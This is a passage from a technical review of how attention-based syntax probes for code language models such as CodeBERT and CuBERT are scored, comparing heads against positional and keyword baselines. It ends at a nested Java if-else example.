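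This is a hypothesis to test, and one of their results counts against it as a full explanation. The models they studied recovered around half of the data-flow links, which join names to names, but only 30 to 40 per cent of all syntactic relations. Averaging reduces the weights between split names too, so if splitting were the main cause, the models should have recovered data-flow links no better than syntactic relations. Unusually strong attention between mentions of the same variable might explain the difference. It may also be that the models really do relate keywords to names only weakly.

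### Separating tokenisation from learned structure

The easiest check is to score the same stored attention maps under the sum, the mean, the first piece and the largest piece, which doesn't require rerunning the model. If keywords attend less to names than to other keywords under all four rules, the merging rule is probably not responsible. If the gap appears only under the mean, the result is doubtful, but its absence under the sum is not conclusive, because summing inflates the scores of long names.

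Each rule therefore needs its own baseline. Artificial attention maps, such as even attention or attention to the next subword, can go through the same mapping, merging and cut-off as the real ones. Any keyword-to-name gap they produce must come from tokenisation or position. They also show when a cut-off is too low for short inputs. With eight subwords, even attention gives every position 0.125, so at a cut-off of 0.05 a head that attends evenly would appear to link every pair.

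Splitting the results by the number of pieces per name tests more directly whether fragmentation causes the gap. If it does, the gap should be small for one-piece names and grow with each additional piece. However, one-piece names such as `i`, `x` and `self` are also short and very common, and a model might treat them differently for those reasons instead.

Renaming variables removes part of that confusion. Replacing `_exit_code` with `y` throughout a program leaves the shape of the tree unchanged, so the same pairs count as correct. If the score rises sharply, fragmentation may have been lowering it. Renaming also shortens the input, from 11 subwords to 8 in the example, which raises the average weight, so an analyst should recompute the baselines afterward.

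Renaming can affect the model's behaviour too. Li and colleagues tested nine models, with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters, on bug fixing, summarisation and translation between Python and Java. They applied 24 rewrites to the inputs, each changing naming style or spacing but not what the program does. Among the inputs that a rewrite altered, the model's answer switched between correct and incorrect in 9.3 per cent of cases for naming and 8.3 per cent for spacing.

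In their results for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the naming rewrites changed the outcome in 10.6 per cent of programs where the pieces of some name changed, and in 6.6 per cent of programs where no name's pieces changed. The difference suggests that the pieces matter, though it may partly reflect program length, since a program with more names is more likely to contain one whose pieces change. The 6.6 per cent shows that a new naming style can alter the outcome even when the pieces stay the same, so a renaming test should include a control in which one-piece names replace other one-piece names.

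Changing the spacing in code changes the subwords but not the names. A parser builds the same tree for `if x>0:y=x` as for `if x > 0: y = x`, so a difference in score must come from the model or the mapping. Both versions should use common formatting. One of Li and colleagues' rewrites turns `()` into `( )`, which they found on GitHub only about a thousandth as often as `()`. When they compared Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's hidden states before and after this rewrite, the similarity stayed low even in the middle layers. They interpret this as the model treating the two versions as different in meaning, but the unfamiliar formatting could also explain the low similarity.

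For most of the other rewrites, the similarity was close to zero at the input, rose in the middle layers and fell again at the end. The low starting point is expected because different subwords begin with different vectors. The later rise suggests that the middle layers partly compensate for differences in tokenisation. If that also holds for syntactic information, renaming and respacing should change alignment scores from early layers more than those from middle layers, which would complicate comparisons between layers.

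### Aggregating over tree nodes

Some recent tools analyze whole constructs as well as individual code tokens. *TokenScope* can group attention and confidence measures by token, expression, statement, line or block. ASTrust (Palacio et al., 2024) uses the probabilities a model assigned to the tokens it generated. According to *PROTOCODE* (Bodla and Yang, 2025), ASTrust maps these tokens to the leaves of the syntax tree and gives each inner node the combined confidence of the leaves below it.

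*PROTOCODE* chooses example programs to place in the model's prompt and estimates how strongly each generated token depends on them, using the gradient of the similarity between the examples' vectors and the token's. It then spreads these scores through the tree to show which constructs the examples influenced most. Bodla and Yang argue that this avoids storing a probability for every word in the vocabulary at each step, which they say ASTrust must do when the model samples its output.

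Every such method needs a rule for how much a name split into several subwords counts. Suppose a model generates `_exit_code = x` and assigns probabilities of 0.2, 1, 1 and 1 to the subwords of the name, 0.9 to `=` and 0.4 to `x`. The average over all six subwords is 0.75. Averaging within the name first and then over the three code tokens gives 0.70. But the probability of the complete name is the product of its subword probabilities, 0.2, and using that value gives the assignment a confidence of 0.50. The first two scores are higher because the easily predicted later subwords raise the average despite the model's uncertainty about which name to write.

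The result will look like a syntax tree whatever the model has learned, because the parser supplied the structure. Even random numbers assigned to the leaves would produce a value for every expression and block. In the snippet, `block`, `expression_statement` and `assignment` cover the same tokens, so any of these averages gives all three the same score. The scores match because of the grammar, so the match isn't evidence of whether the model represents any of the three.

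## How much strong attention falls on syntactic pairs

Merging subwords produces an attention map with one weight for every ordered pair of code tokens. A simple way to score the map against a syntax tree is to keep only the large weights and count how many join siblings. Wan and colleagues did this for CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT and concluded that attention aligns strongly with syntax. Anand and colleagues repeated the analysis with other settings and concluded that attention misses most syntactic relations. The results conflict less than they seem to because the papers measured different things.

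### The measure and its best scores

For one head, let $\alpha_{ij}(c)$ be the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$ in snippet $c$, and let $f(i,j)$ be 1 if the two tokens are siblings and 0 otherwise. With a threshold $\theta$, the score over a set of snippets $C$ is

$$p(f) = \frac{\sum_{c \in C}\sum_{i,j} \mathbb{1}[\alpha_{ij}(c) > \theta]\; f(i,j)}{\sum_{c \in C}\sum_{i,j} \mathbb{1}[\alpha_{ij}(c) > \theta]}$$

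The denominator counts the strong weights, and the numerator counts those that join siblings. At a threshold of 0.3, the invented head that gives `y` and the last `x` a weight of 0.36 each from `=` has two strong weights from that token. Both fall on siblings, so the token alone would score 100 per cent. If the scaled scores behind those weights were 1.5 instead of 2, both weights would drop to just under 0.3 and the token would add nothing to either count. The same would happen with the original scores in an 80-token program, where the extra positions would reduce each weight to 0.08.

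Wan and colleagues set the threshold at 0.3 and left its effect to future work. They drew 5,000 random snippets from the training portion of CodeSearchNet (presumably 5,000 for each of Python, Java and PHP, though the paper gives only one number) and cut long ones to 512 tokens. Of each model's 144 heads, they reported only those with at least 100 strong weights. The best head scored 67.25 per cent in CodeBERT (layer 11) and 59 per cent in GraphCodeBERT (layer 12). They concluded that the alignment is strongest in the deeper layers, which they attributed to a greater capacity to capture long distances.

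The formula, the threshold and the minimum of 100 come from *BERTology Meets Biology*, a study of protein models by Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020). They counted how often strong attention joined two amino acids that touch in the folded protein. The best head in each of their five models scored between 44.5 and 63.2 per cent, while only 1.3 per cent of all pairs touch. They tested the scores against that base rate, correcting for the number of heads, and compared them with scores from shuffled attention. Wan and colleagues report none of these checks.

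Switching from proteins to code also affects the scores. The protein study counted two amino acids as a contact only if they were at least six positions apart in the sequence, so a head that attended only to adjacent positions would have scored zero. Siblings in code are often adjacent or two tokens apart, so such a head can score above zero on code.

### What position alone would score

The score measures precision, the share of strong attention weights that fall on sibling pairs, and doesn't show how many of the sibling pairs receive strong weights. To interpret it, a reader also needs the score that a head without any syntactic information would get.

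In `if x > 0: y = x`, 7 of the 28 pairs are siblings, so a head picking pairs at random would score 25 per cent on average. A head that always attended to the next token would score 57 per cent, because four of its seven links join siblings. Wan and colleagues seem to have foreseen this, since their footnote excludes adjacent tokens. But the footnote is attached to the definition of $f$, so it is unclear whether adjacent pairs stay in the denominator and always count as misses, or drop out of the calculation.

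| Head | Adjacent siblings count as hits | Adjacent pairs count as misses | Adjacent pairs drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 25% (7 of 28) | 11% (3 of 28) | 14% (3 of 21) |
| Always the next token | 57% (4 of 7) | 0% (0 of 7) | no links left |
| Always two tokens ahead | 33% (2 of 6) | 33% (2 of 6) | 33% (2 of 6) |

Under either reading of the footnote, a next-token head can't produce a high score, but a head that attends two tokens ahead still can, and it scores well above random pairs. Wan and colleagues illustrate a syntactic pair with `for` and `in`. In a loop with a single variable, such as `for n in items:`, `in` always comes two tokens after `for`. Lists and calls are even more regular. In `f(a, b, c)`, a two-ahead head makes six links, and five of them (83 per cent) join siblings. A positional head could therefore plausibly reach 67 per cent on code with many calls, even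 with adjacent tokens excluded.

A base rate from random pairs becomes less useful as programs get longer. If the snippet appears ten times, once per line, the number of pairs grows from 28 to 3,160 but sibling pairs grow only from 7 to 70, so random pairs would score 2 per cent. A next-token head would still score 51 per cent. With adjacent pairs excluded, a head that attends two tokens ahead would score 26 per cent against a base rate of 1 per cent. A paper could therefore report that its best head beats the base rate by a factor of 25 when the head only follows position.

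The formula also includes each token's attention weight to itself. A token has the same parent as itself, so the formula, taken literally, would give a score of 100 per cent to a head in which every token attended only to itself. Wan and colleagues don't explain how they handled this case.

### Variability as a test for positional heads

To separate heads that follow position from heads that respond to content, Wan and colleagues borrowed a second measure from Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*. For each pair of positions it compares the weight in a given snippet with the average weight $\bar\alpha_{ij}$ over all snippets:

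$$V = \frac{\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} \left|\alpha_{ij}(c) - \bar\alpha_{ij}\right|}{2\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}(c)}$$

A head that produces the same weights regardless of the tokens has a variability of 0, and higher values suggest that the weights depend on content. Both papers use only the first ten tokens of each input, so that every position has enough data.

The condition $j \le i$ suits Vig and Belinkov's model, GPT-2, an English-language decoder. In an encoder such as CodeBERT, a head that attends only to the next token puts all its weight on later positions, so both sums are zero and the head's variability is undefined. *Improving word mover's distance by leveraging self-attention matrix* (2022) adapts the measure to BERT by summing over all positions. Wan and colleagues' paper gives the version with $j \le i$, although their code may differ.

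Even with that corrected, length can pass for content. A head that spreads its attention evenly over an encoder's input gives every position $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. Take one snippet of 20 tokens and another of 60. The weights are 0.05 and 0.017, and the variability comes out at 0.25, although the head ignores content completely. Wan and colleagues report exactly 0.25 for a CodeBERT head that they describe as spreading attention evenly. (They also write that the same head, number 11 in layer 5, focuses on the next token. The caption of their figure assigns that behaviour to a head in layer 2.)

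Names split into different numbers of subwords, which has a similar effect. A head that always attends to the next subword follows a fixed rule, but its attention map varies with the names after averaging over subwords. The opposite error is also possible. A head that attends to brackets could appear positional in the first ten tokens of a Python function, because these are mostly the signature, with `def`, a name and an opening bracket in the same places each time.

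Even if the measure worked perfectly, high variability would only rule out a fixed positional pattern. A head that always attended to the nearest comma would also be highly variable, yet it would need no information about nesting. A head with low variability can also have a high alignment score. In GPT-2, the head that aligned best with English grammar was also the most positional, with a variability of 0.004, although Vig and Belinkov had expected positional heads to align poorly. Wan and colleagues repeat that expectation for code. The GPT-2 head attended to the previous token, and 42 per cent of its attention fell on grammatically related words, which is also the chance that two adjacent tokens in Vig and Belinkov's text were related.

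Wan and colleagues describe their best CodeBERT head as content-dependent, which may well be right. A stronger check would score the head's attention map for one program against the tree of another program of the same length. A head that responded to the actual code would lose most of its score, unlike one that responded only to position.

### The re-analysis with a lower threshold

Anand and colleagues took 3,000 Python functions from CodeSearchNet's test set, removed comments and documentation, and computed recall as well as precision. At a threshold of 0.3 they found high precision but very low recall, never much above a quarter in the models they plotted. They then computed the F-score, which combines precision and recall, at a range of thresholds. For most heads it peaked at a threshold of about 0.05, which they used afterward.

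They object that a threshold of 0.3 discards more than 99.5 per cent of all attention weights. This is true, but any sensible threshold will discard most weights, because most pairs of tokens in a long function have nothing to do with each other. In CodeBERT, 0.14 per cent of the weights exceed 0.3 and another 1.48 per cent lie between 0.05 and 0.3, so their own threshold of 0.05 also discards over 98 per cent. The low recall is a stronger objection than the share of weights discarded.

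They also object that the heads with the best precision often attend only to the next token. As an example, they print the attention maps of two heads from layer 9 of CodeBERT for the start of one function. The head with the best precision attends mostly to the next token, while the head with the best F-score has a more varied map. They explain the high precision by saying that a code token is always syntactically related to the next one unless a line break separates them. That claim is too strong under the shared-parent definition, because in the running example `if` and `x` are not siblings, nor are `0` and `:`, or `:` and `y`. The other four of the seven neighbouring pairs are siblings, which is still enough to give a next-token head high precision.

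Anand and colleagues' explanation doesn't fit Wan and colleagues' footnote, which excludes adjacent pairs. Under that rule, a next-token head would score zero or drop out. Anand and colleagues don't mention the exclusion, and their explanation only makes sense if adjacent siblings counted as hits, so they probably reproduced a different version of the measure. Their criticism applies to any study that counts adjacent pairs, but it can't explain the 67.25 per cent unless Wan and colleagues' code differs from the footnote. A head that attends two tokens ahead is a more likely problem for that figure.

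Position can also raise the F-score. On the ten-line program, with adjacent siblings counted, a next-token head makes 79 links and 40 of them match sibling pairs. There are 140 ordered sibling pairs in total, so its F-score is 0.37. The F-scores that Anand and colleagues plot for CodeBERT and CodeT5 stay below 0.4. The toy program is more regular than real code, but the comparison suggests that their best heads should also be compared with a positional baseline.

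The two papers disagree most openly about how alignment changes with depth. Wan and colleagues found the best alignment in the last two layers, whereas Anand and colleagues found that the share of relations recovered falls in the deeper layers of encoder-only models such as CodeBERT, though not in encoder-decoder models such as CodeT5. They attribute their disagreement with Wan and colleagues to the lower threshold and to choosing heads by F-score instead of precision. The treatment of adjacent tokens probably changed too, and nobody varied these settings one at a time, so the cause remains uncertain.

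Both findings could be correct. A head in a deep layer might produce few strong weights but place most of them on siblings. The minimum of 100 strong weights allows extreme cases of this. If each of the 5,000 snippets had 100 tokens, and each token had two siblings, there would be a million ordered sibling pairs. A head with 100 strong weights, 67 of them correct, would score 67 per cent while covering fewer than one pair in ten thousand.

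### The limit that softmax puts on recall

Recall at a threshold of 0.3 is low partly because the attention weights leaving a token sum to 1. If $k$ of them exceed a threshold $\theta$, then $k\theta < 1$, so a token can have at most 3 targets at a threshold of 0.3 and at most 19 at 0.05. In any one head, a token with $s$ siblings can therefore attend above the threshold to at most $\min(s, k)$ of them.

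| Construct | Siblings per token | Highest recall at 0.3 | Highest recall at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x > 0` | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Arguments in `f(a, b, c)` | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| List of 10 names | 20 | 15% | 95% |
| List of 20 names | 40 | 7.5% | 47.5% |

The counts include commas and brackets, and treat each direction of a pair separately. If a study accepts a pair when attention is strong in either direction, the limits can be up to twice as high.

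The limit can matter even in ordinary code, where most constructs are short, because the number of sibling pairs grows with the square of a construct's length. A list of 20 names contains 1,640 ordered sibling pairs, about as many as 273 comparisons like `x > 0` combined. If a study pools all pairs before computing recall, a few long lists can sharply lower the result.

Averaging over subwords adds a stricter limit for names. The weight to a name split into four pieces can't exceed 0.25, so at a threshold of 0.3 every sibling pair with such a name as its target would count as missed, however the head distributes its attention. A threshold of 0.05 avoids this problem for names of fewer than 20 pieces.

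The softmax limit is therefore a good reason to doubt recall figures at a threshold of 0.3. Few tokens have more than 19 siblings, however, so the limit does little to explain why Anand and colleagues still recovered only 30 to 40 per cent of syntactic relations at 0.05.

### Choosing the best of many heads

Both papers report the best heads, which raises the scores partly by chance. If each of 144 heads had a true precision of 50 per cent and just 100 strong weights, the best would be expected to score about 63 per cent by luck. Most heads probably have far more than 100 strong weights in 5,000 snippets, so luck is unlikely to explain much of Wan and colleagues' peak, but they don't report how many the best head had. Choosing the head on half the snippets and scoring it on the other half would settle the question.

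The second effect doesn't shrink with more data. If different heads attend at different fixed offsets, choosing the best head means choosing the offset that agrees best with the tree. That head would score just as well on new snippets, because siblings would tend to occur at that offset there too. Comparing against shuffled attention doesn't control for this. Vig and colleagues shuffled the attention weights leaving each token, which destroys a head's positional pattern along with everything else, so a purely positional head would easily beat its shuffled version. They also tried models with random parameters, but these produced no attention weights above 0.3, so there was no score to compare with.

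Choosing a single head can also make a model look worse. Anand and colleagues conclude that attention fails to encode most code relations, but their recall figures describe only the head with the best F-score in each layer, and different heads may cover different relations. In the running example, a next-token head finds four of the seven sibling pairs and a two-ahead head finds two others, for six in total. Both heads are purely positional, though, and fewer than half of their 13 links are correct. A study would need to report precision and recall for the combined heads to support a claim about what a whole layer misses.

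### Significance tests on large samples

A study can test every head and count how many pass, instead of choosing a best head. Ma, Liu and colleagues did this in *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models* (2024) for three relations between parts of a program: control flow (which statement can run next), control dependency (which condition decides whether a statement runs) and data dependency. None of these is a syntax-tree relation, but the method would work the same way for siblings. For each head, they compared the attention weights of related tokens with those of unrelated ones, using a paired t-test at the 0.01 significance level.

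Nearly every head passed the test for control flow. In CodeBERT, 129 of the 144 heads passed on Java programs and 141 passed on C and C++ programs. A test that almost every head passes can't identify specialists, though Ma and colleagues interpret their attention results as evidence that different heads specialise in different roles. Control flow usually links neighbouring statements, so a head that merely favoured nearby tokens would probably pass.

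The large sample makes the test easy to pass. With 10,000 inputs, a mean difference of about 2.3 per cent of a standard deviation is enough to pass a one-sided test at this level. If the difference had a standard deviation of 0.05 across inputs, an average advantage of 0.0012 in attention weight would pass. Ma and colleagues don't report the size of the differences. They also don't correct for testing many heads, but that matters less, because 144 tests at 0.01 would produce only one or two false positives if no head had a real preference.

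Ma and colleagues used only 100 inputs for three larger models, including the 2023 decoders StarCoder and CodeLlama. This raises the smallest detectable difference tenfold, so the counts of passing heads aren't comparable with those for the smaller models. None of StarCoder's 1,920 heads passed for control dependency. If there were no difference, about 19 would pass by chance, so unrelated tokens must have received more attention in nearly every head. Ma and colleagues suggest that decoders concentrate on local information to predict the next token. A result this uniform could also come from the set-up, for example from a large weight on some unrelated token. The table lists 977 passing heads for data dependency in CodeLlama, which has only 960 heads according to the paper, so the table's counts need to be treated with caution.

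They also found that mostly the same heads passed for both sets of programs, and took this as a sign of patterns shared across languages. For control flow, the overlap is almost inevitable because 129 and 141 of the 144 heads passed. The overlap for control dependency is more informative, since 63 of the 65 CodeBERT heads that passed on Java also passed on C and C++, and only about 42 would be expected to by chance. Something carries over between the languages, but it could be a preference for nearby tokens.

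### Applying the measure to decoders

Most current code models are decoders. The softmax limit applies to them too, because each position's attention weights still sum to 1 (*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, 2025). A token in a decoder can't attend to later tokens, so a head can link a sibling pair in only one direction, and recall can't exceed 50 per cent when both directions are counted.

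The threshold also needs adjusting at the start of the input. The first token can attend only to itself, with a weight of 1. A head that spreads its attention evenly would have two weights of 0.5 at the second token and three of 0.33 at the third, so a threshold of 0.3 would count six "strong" weights among the first three tokens.

A larger problem is that attention heads tend to put unused attention on the first token. Vig and Belinkov found that 57 per cent of GPT-2's attention went there on average, and they excluded it from their analysis. With 0.43 left to distribute, a token can have only one other target above 0.3 and at most eight above 0.05. Some heads gave the first token more than 97 per cent, so no other weight could exceed 0.05, whatever pattern the remaining weights followed. This may partly explain why Anand and colleagues recovered hardly any relations from the deeper layers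 of CodeGen, a decoder with 3.7 billion parameters. They don't mention excluding the first token. Dividing the remaining weights by their sum before applying the threshold would show whether they follow a pattern, though that pattern may have little effect on the output if the head gives nearly all its attention to the first token.

*Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (2025) studies attention in decoders to find heads that help a model close the right number of brackets, rather than to score agreement with a tree. One head, in layer 27, pushes the model towards two closing brackets even when the code needs three or four. Counting strong weights on sibling pairs would not reveal this error, because the count does not measure which token the head makes more likely.

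## Predicting the related token, against position and keyword rules

Attachment accuracy scores each kind of relation separately and needs no threshold, unlike a count of strong weights, which mixes all kinds of sibling pairs together. It measures how often an attention head's largest weight from one end of a labelled edge falls on the other end, for example how often a function's name attends most to its first argument. Shen and colleagues used it to compare code models with simple rules based on position and keywords, and the rules generally did better.

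### How the score works

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, developed the method for BERT and English dependency trees. Let $E_r$ be the set of edges of relation $r$, each running from a starting token $s$ to a dependent $t$. The top-$k$ accuracy of attention head $a$ on that relation is

$$\text{acc}_k(a,r) = \frac{1}{|E_r|}\sum_{(s,t)\in E_r}\mathbb{1}\left[\,t \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest } \alpha^{a}_{sj}\right]$$

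If `y` in the running example gives 0.4 of its attention to `=` and 0.3 to the last `x`, the edge from the assignment's target to its value is a miss at $k=1$ and a hit at $k=2$. Only the rank of the weight matters, so a weight of 0.06 is enough for a hit if every other weight is smaller.

Different heads can be best at different relations. In BERT, one head linked determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3 per cent accuracy, and another linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8 per cent. The best single head for all relations together reached only 34.5 per cent. Clark and colleagues also scored a fixed-offset rule for each relation, such as "the word two places to the left". The rule scored 51.7 per cent for determiners and 40.0 per cent for objects, so those two heads were clearly doing more than picking the word at a fixed offset. For nouns that modify other nouns, the rule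 scored 70.2 per cent and the best head 70.4 per cent, so that head's accuracy is no evidence that it uses anything beyond word order.

### CodeSyntax and its baselines

Shen and colleagues built the CodeSyntax dataset to run the same test on code. It has 18,701 Python functions with 1,342,050 edges of 43 types, and 13,711 Java functions with 864,411 edges of 39 types. They excluded functions that appear in the training data of CuBERT and CodeBERT. Their published breakdown covers 34 of the Python types and 38 of the Java types. Most of the missing Python types belong to comprehensions, the compact loops inside brackets.

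For each relation they take the model's best head, and the overall score is the plain average over relations. They compare it with three baselines:

- The offset rule always picks the token a fixed number of places ahead. They try every offset from 0 to 512 and keep the best one for each relation.
- The keyword rule always picks the next occurrence of one fixed keyword, such as `else`.
- The combined rule uses whichever of the two works better for the relation.

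For $k$ above 1, they add further offsets or keywords one at a time, each time choosing the one that helps most.

These rules can do surprisingly well. Suppose the snippet is on two lines, with `y = x` indented below the condition. Python's *tokenize* module then produces two extra tokens before `y`, one for the line break and one for the indentation. The best offsets for the snippet's five labelled edges are 1 (from `if` to its condition), 7 (from `if` to its body), 6 (from the condition to the body), and 2 for both the comparison and the assignment, and all five give the right answer. If the snippet is on one line, as in `if x > 0: y = x`, the offsets for the two edges into the body fail because both land on the last `x`. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the rules are evidently fitted to how people lay out code.

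### The scores

The table shows top-1 accuracy averaged over relations. In the "first token" columns, a prediction is correct only if it is the first token of the dependent, while in the "any token" columns it can be any token in the dependent.

| Rule or model | Python, first token | Python, any token | Java, first token | Java, any token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | 43.6 | 63.6 | 52.7 | 69.4 |
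| Keyword | 15.7 | 22.2 | 22.4 | 40.9 |
| Combined | 49.4 | 66.8 | 60.4 | 75.7 |
| CuBERT | 39.2 | 64.3 | 39.7 | 72.1 |
| CodeBERT | 33.1 | 56.0 | 36.3 | 62.7 |
| RoBERTa | 34.5 | 49.4 | 34.7 | 59.8 |

On the first-token measure, which Shen and colleagues treat as the main one, every model scores below the offset rule alone. The combined rule beats CuBERT by 10 points in Python and 21 in Java. GraphCodeBERT, which is also trained on data flow, scores 39.3 on Python, about level with CuBERT and 6 points above CodeBERT. Shen and colleagues conclude that models trained on code still do not understand its syntax.

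Allowing more guesses narrows the gap without reversing it. At $k=20$, CuBERT finds the Python dependent 91.4 per cent of the time and RoBERTa 91.3 per cent, while guessing twenty fixed offsets finds it 94.9 per cent of the time. With that many guesses, the measure hardly distinguishes one method from another.

The plain average gives rare relations a lot of influence. One Python relation, from an exception handler to the `finally` block, has 48 edges in the whole dataset, and probably about a dozen in the test portion, since its published scores are all multiples of one twelfth. It counts as much as function calls, which have 110,949 edges. Weighting the named relations by their frequency in the dataset would put CuBERT further behind the offset rule, at about 54 against 65, because CuBERT does badly on calls and assignments.

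### Where the rule wins and where it loses

CuBERT beats the offset rule on 10 of the 34 Python relations, ties on 4 and loses on 20. The distribution of these wins and losses is more informative than the average. The table shows some of the most common relations, scored by first token.

| Python relation | Best offset | Offset rule | CuBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if` to condition | 1 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
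| `for` to loop variable | 1 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Function to arguments | 2 | 93.2 | 59.3 |
| Object to attribute | 2 | 82.3 | 76.7 |
| Assignment target to value | 2 | 71.2 | 39.8 |
| `for` to the thing it loops over | 3 | 77.4 | 34.1 |
| `if` to body | 7 | 23.1 | 31.5 |
| `if` to `else` | 17 | 5.7 | 92.7 |

When the related token is the next token, CuBERT and the position rule tie. A single attention head that always attends to the next token would produce these scores. The best offset is two tokens ahead for 14 of the 34 relations, since Python tends to put a single operator, dot or bracket between two related parts. CuBERT scores lower than the rule on 11 of those 14.

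A head that always attended two code tokens ahead would score 93.2 on calls. The best of CuBERT's 384 heads scores 59.3, so the model evidently has no such head. Such a head would not show that CuBERT had learned syntax, so it is hard to see why lacking one should suggest that it hasn't.

In Java, conditions have a bracket in front of them, as in `if (x > 0)`, so the first token of the condition is two places after `if` instead of one, as it is in Python. This barely affects the offset rule, which scores 96.5. The Java version of CuBERT scores 58.2, compared with 98.8 for the Python version. Since the main difference is one bracket, the gap probably doesn't mean that the model understands conditions much better in Python than in Java.

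The rule does best on Java's `for` loops because programmers so often write the same loop. In `for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)`, the condition begins exactly seven tokens after `for`. Always choosing the token seven ahead gets 84.8 per cent of these edges right, while CuBERT gets 10.5 per cent. The grammar doesn't require this spacing, since it allows almost anything before the first semicolon. With `Node p = head.next` there instead, the condition would begin nine tokens after `for` and the rule would fail.

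CuBERT improves most over the offset rule on the link from `if` to `else`, where the gap varies too much for any fixed offset to work. A head that simply attended to the next `else` could also do well, so this result alone is weak evidence that the model has learned structure. Nested statements are a better test, because the next `else` after an outer `if` may belong to an inner one. Shen and colleagues inspected 50 of CuBERT's errors on this relation in each language. In 34 of the Python errors and 42 of the Java ones, the code had nested `if` statements or several close together. In another 11 Python errors, the head predicted a different keyword inside the body, such as `while`.

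This pattern suggests keyword matching, though it isn't conclusive. CuBERT errs on only 7.3 per cent of the Python `if`–`else` links, so errors involving nested or neighbouring `if` statements amount to about 5 per cent of all cases. The paper does not report how many of the test cases involved such statements. If 5 per cent did, the head failed on all of them, but if 30 per cent did, it got most of them right.

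### Which token counts as right

Under the any-token measure, CuBERT moves slightly ahead of the offset rule in both languages, but the combined rule still scores 2.5 points higher in Python and 3.6 in Java. Part of the rise comes from blocks being large targets. A rule of "14 tokens ahead" lands in the body of a Python `while` loop 92.6 per cent of the time.

CuBERT's score for linking a Python loop variable to what the loop runs over rises from 58.3 to 98.8, while the offset rule stays at 77.4. The offset rule fails when the loop has two variables, as in `for i, x in pairs:`, and CuBERT apparently doesn't. The first-token measure hid this because the head often picked a later token in the right expression. But the rule "pick the token after the next `in`" would probably match CuBERT here. None of the three baselines can express that rule, since the keyword rule picks the keyword itself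 and the combined rule only chooses between the other two.

The choice of measure also affects the claim that training on code hardly helps. CodeBERT has the same architecture as RoBERTa, which was not trained on a code corpus. On Python, CodeBERT is 1.4 points behind RoBERTa when only the first token counts and 6.6 points ahead when any token counts. Shen and colleagues base that claim on the first comparison. The second suggests that training on code did teach the heads to attend to the right region, or at least to something frequent inside it.

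Every simple statement in Java ends with a semicolon, so the last token of a block or value is often a semicolon. When only the last token counted as correct, CuBERT clearly beat the baselines. Shen and colleagues then removed semicolons from the correct answers and prevented the heads from choosing them, so that attention to semicolons would not affect the score, and CuBERT fell below the baselines. Its earlier lead had come from finding semicolons, which does not require working out where a block ends.

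CuBERT's earlier win was also over a weak baseline. The keyword rule draws on each language's reserved words, which don't include the semicolon. A "next semicolon" rule might well have matched CuBERT before the change. None of this affects first-token scores, because no dependent starts with a semicolon.

On the other hand, the measure may be too strict about brackets. When CuBERT misses a function's argument, it usually attends to a bracket instead. The opening bracket does begin the argument list, so arguably it should count. Clark and colleagues made a similar allowance in English. They counted `'s` as correct when a BERT head linked the possessed noun to it, although the standard annotation linked the noun to the possessor. If 90 per cent of CuBERT's call errors were bracket errors and all of them counted as correct, its score would rise from 59.3 to about 96. But the offset rule would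 also score higher, because the opening bracket comes directly after the function's name and "one ahead" would be right nearly every time.

### Code compared with English

BERT-large, which has the same architecture as CuBERT, does beat the offset rule on English, scoring 64.6 against 47.1. On German, the best model beats the rule by 67.4 to 36.3. CodeBERT itself scores 59.3 on English, so its heads can beat a positional rule under this kind of measure.

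The main difference between Python and English is that attention scores much lower on Python. The regularity of code may make the offset rule harder to beat on Java, but it doesn't explain the Python result, because Python's offset score of 43.6 is below the English one.

Shen and colleagues attribute this to the hierarchy and long distances in code, but other differences in their set-up could also contribute. The English inputs are sentences with about 23 edges each, roughly one per word, while the code inputs are whole functions of up to 512 subwords. A head has many more candidate tokens in a function, whereas length does not affect a fixed offset.

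The direction of attention may matter more. Clark and colleagues scored each relation in both directions and found that dependents usually attended to the word they depend on, rather than the reverse. They suggest this is because each word depends on only one other word but may have several dependents. Shen and colleagues' measure for code scores only the opposite direction, from the starting token to the dependent, so an attention head in which every argument attended back to its function would get no credit. If the English scores include both directions, as the original method does, the comparison favours English.

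### What a loss to the rule can show

The offset rule also has an advantage over any head because it counts code tokens, while the model processes subwords. In `_exit_code = x`, the value is two code tokens after the start of the name but five subwords after it. A head with a fixed subword offset would therefore pick the wrong token whenever a name splits into a different number of subwords. An artificial head with a fixed subword offset, merged like the real ones, would be a fairer baseline. It would probably score lower than the published rule on code with long names, though no one seems to have measured by how much.

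The larger problem is judging the whole model by the score of a single head. Even when the best head is chosen for each relation, the score can miss information spread across several heads. When Clark and colleagues trained a small parser on the attention of all of BERT's heads, it found the correct parent for 77 per cent of words, compared with 34.5 per cent for the best single head. The parser also received word vectors, so its accuracy was not due to attention alone, but it substantially outperformed a version that used a BERT with mostly random weights.

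*Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and Bordia, 2019) likewise found heads that specialized in some relations but none that did well on whole sentences. It concluded that attention weights may reveal little of the syntax that such models are known to learn. Further training on a syntax task left the attention patterns largely unchanged. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) traced which parts of a language model produce the right word in a syntactic transformation. Several heads contributed to each transformation, and none was indispensable. The feed-forward networks, which have no attention weights, contributed more than the heads.

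CodeBERT scores 10 points below the offset rule on Python, yet Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado rebuilt much of the syntax tree from its hidden states. The model therefore encoded syntactic information that a single head's largest attention weight was poorly suited to reveal. The CodeSyntax results show only that, in these encoders, no individual head reliably points from one part of a construct to the first token of another, except where the next token or a keyword gives the answer.

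### Tests in which position and syntax disagree

A win over the baselines would not have proved much either, as the `if`–`else` result shows. A better test uses programs in which simple rules and the tree give different answers. Consider this Java statement:

```
if (a) { if (b) { p(); } else { q(); } } else { r(); }
```

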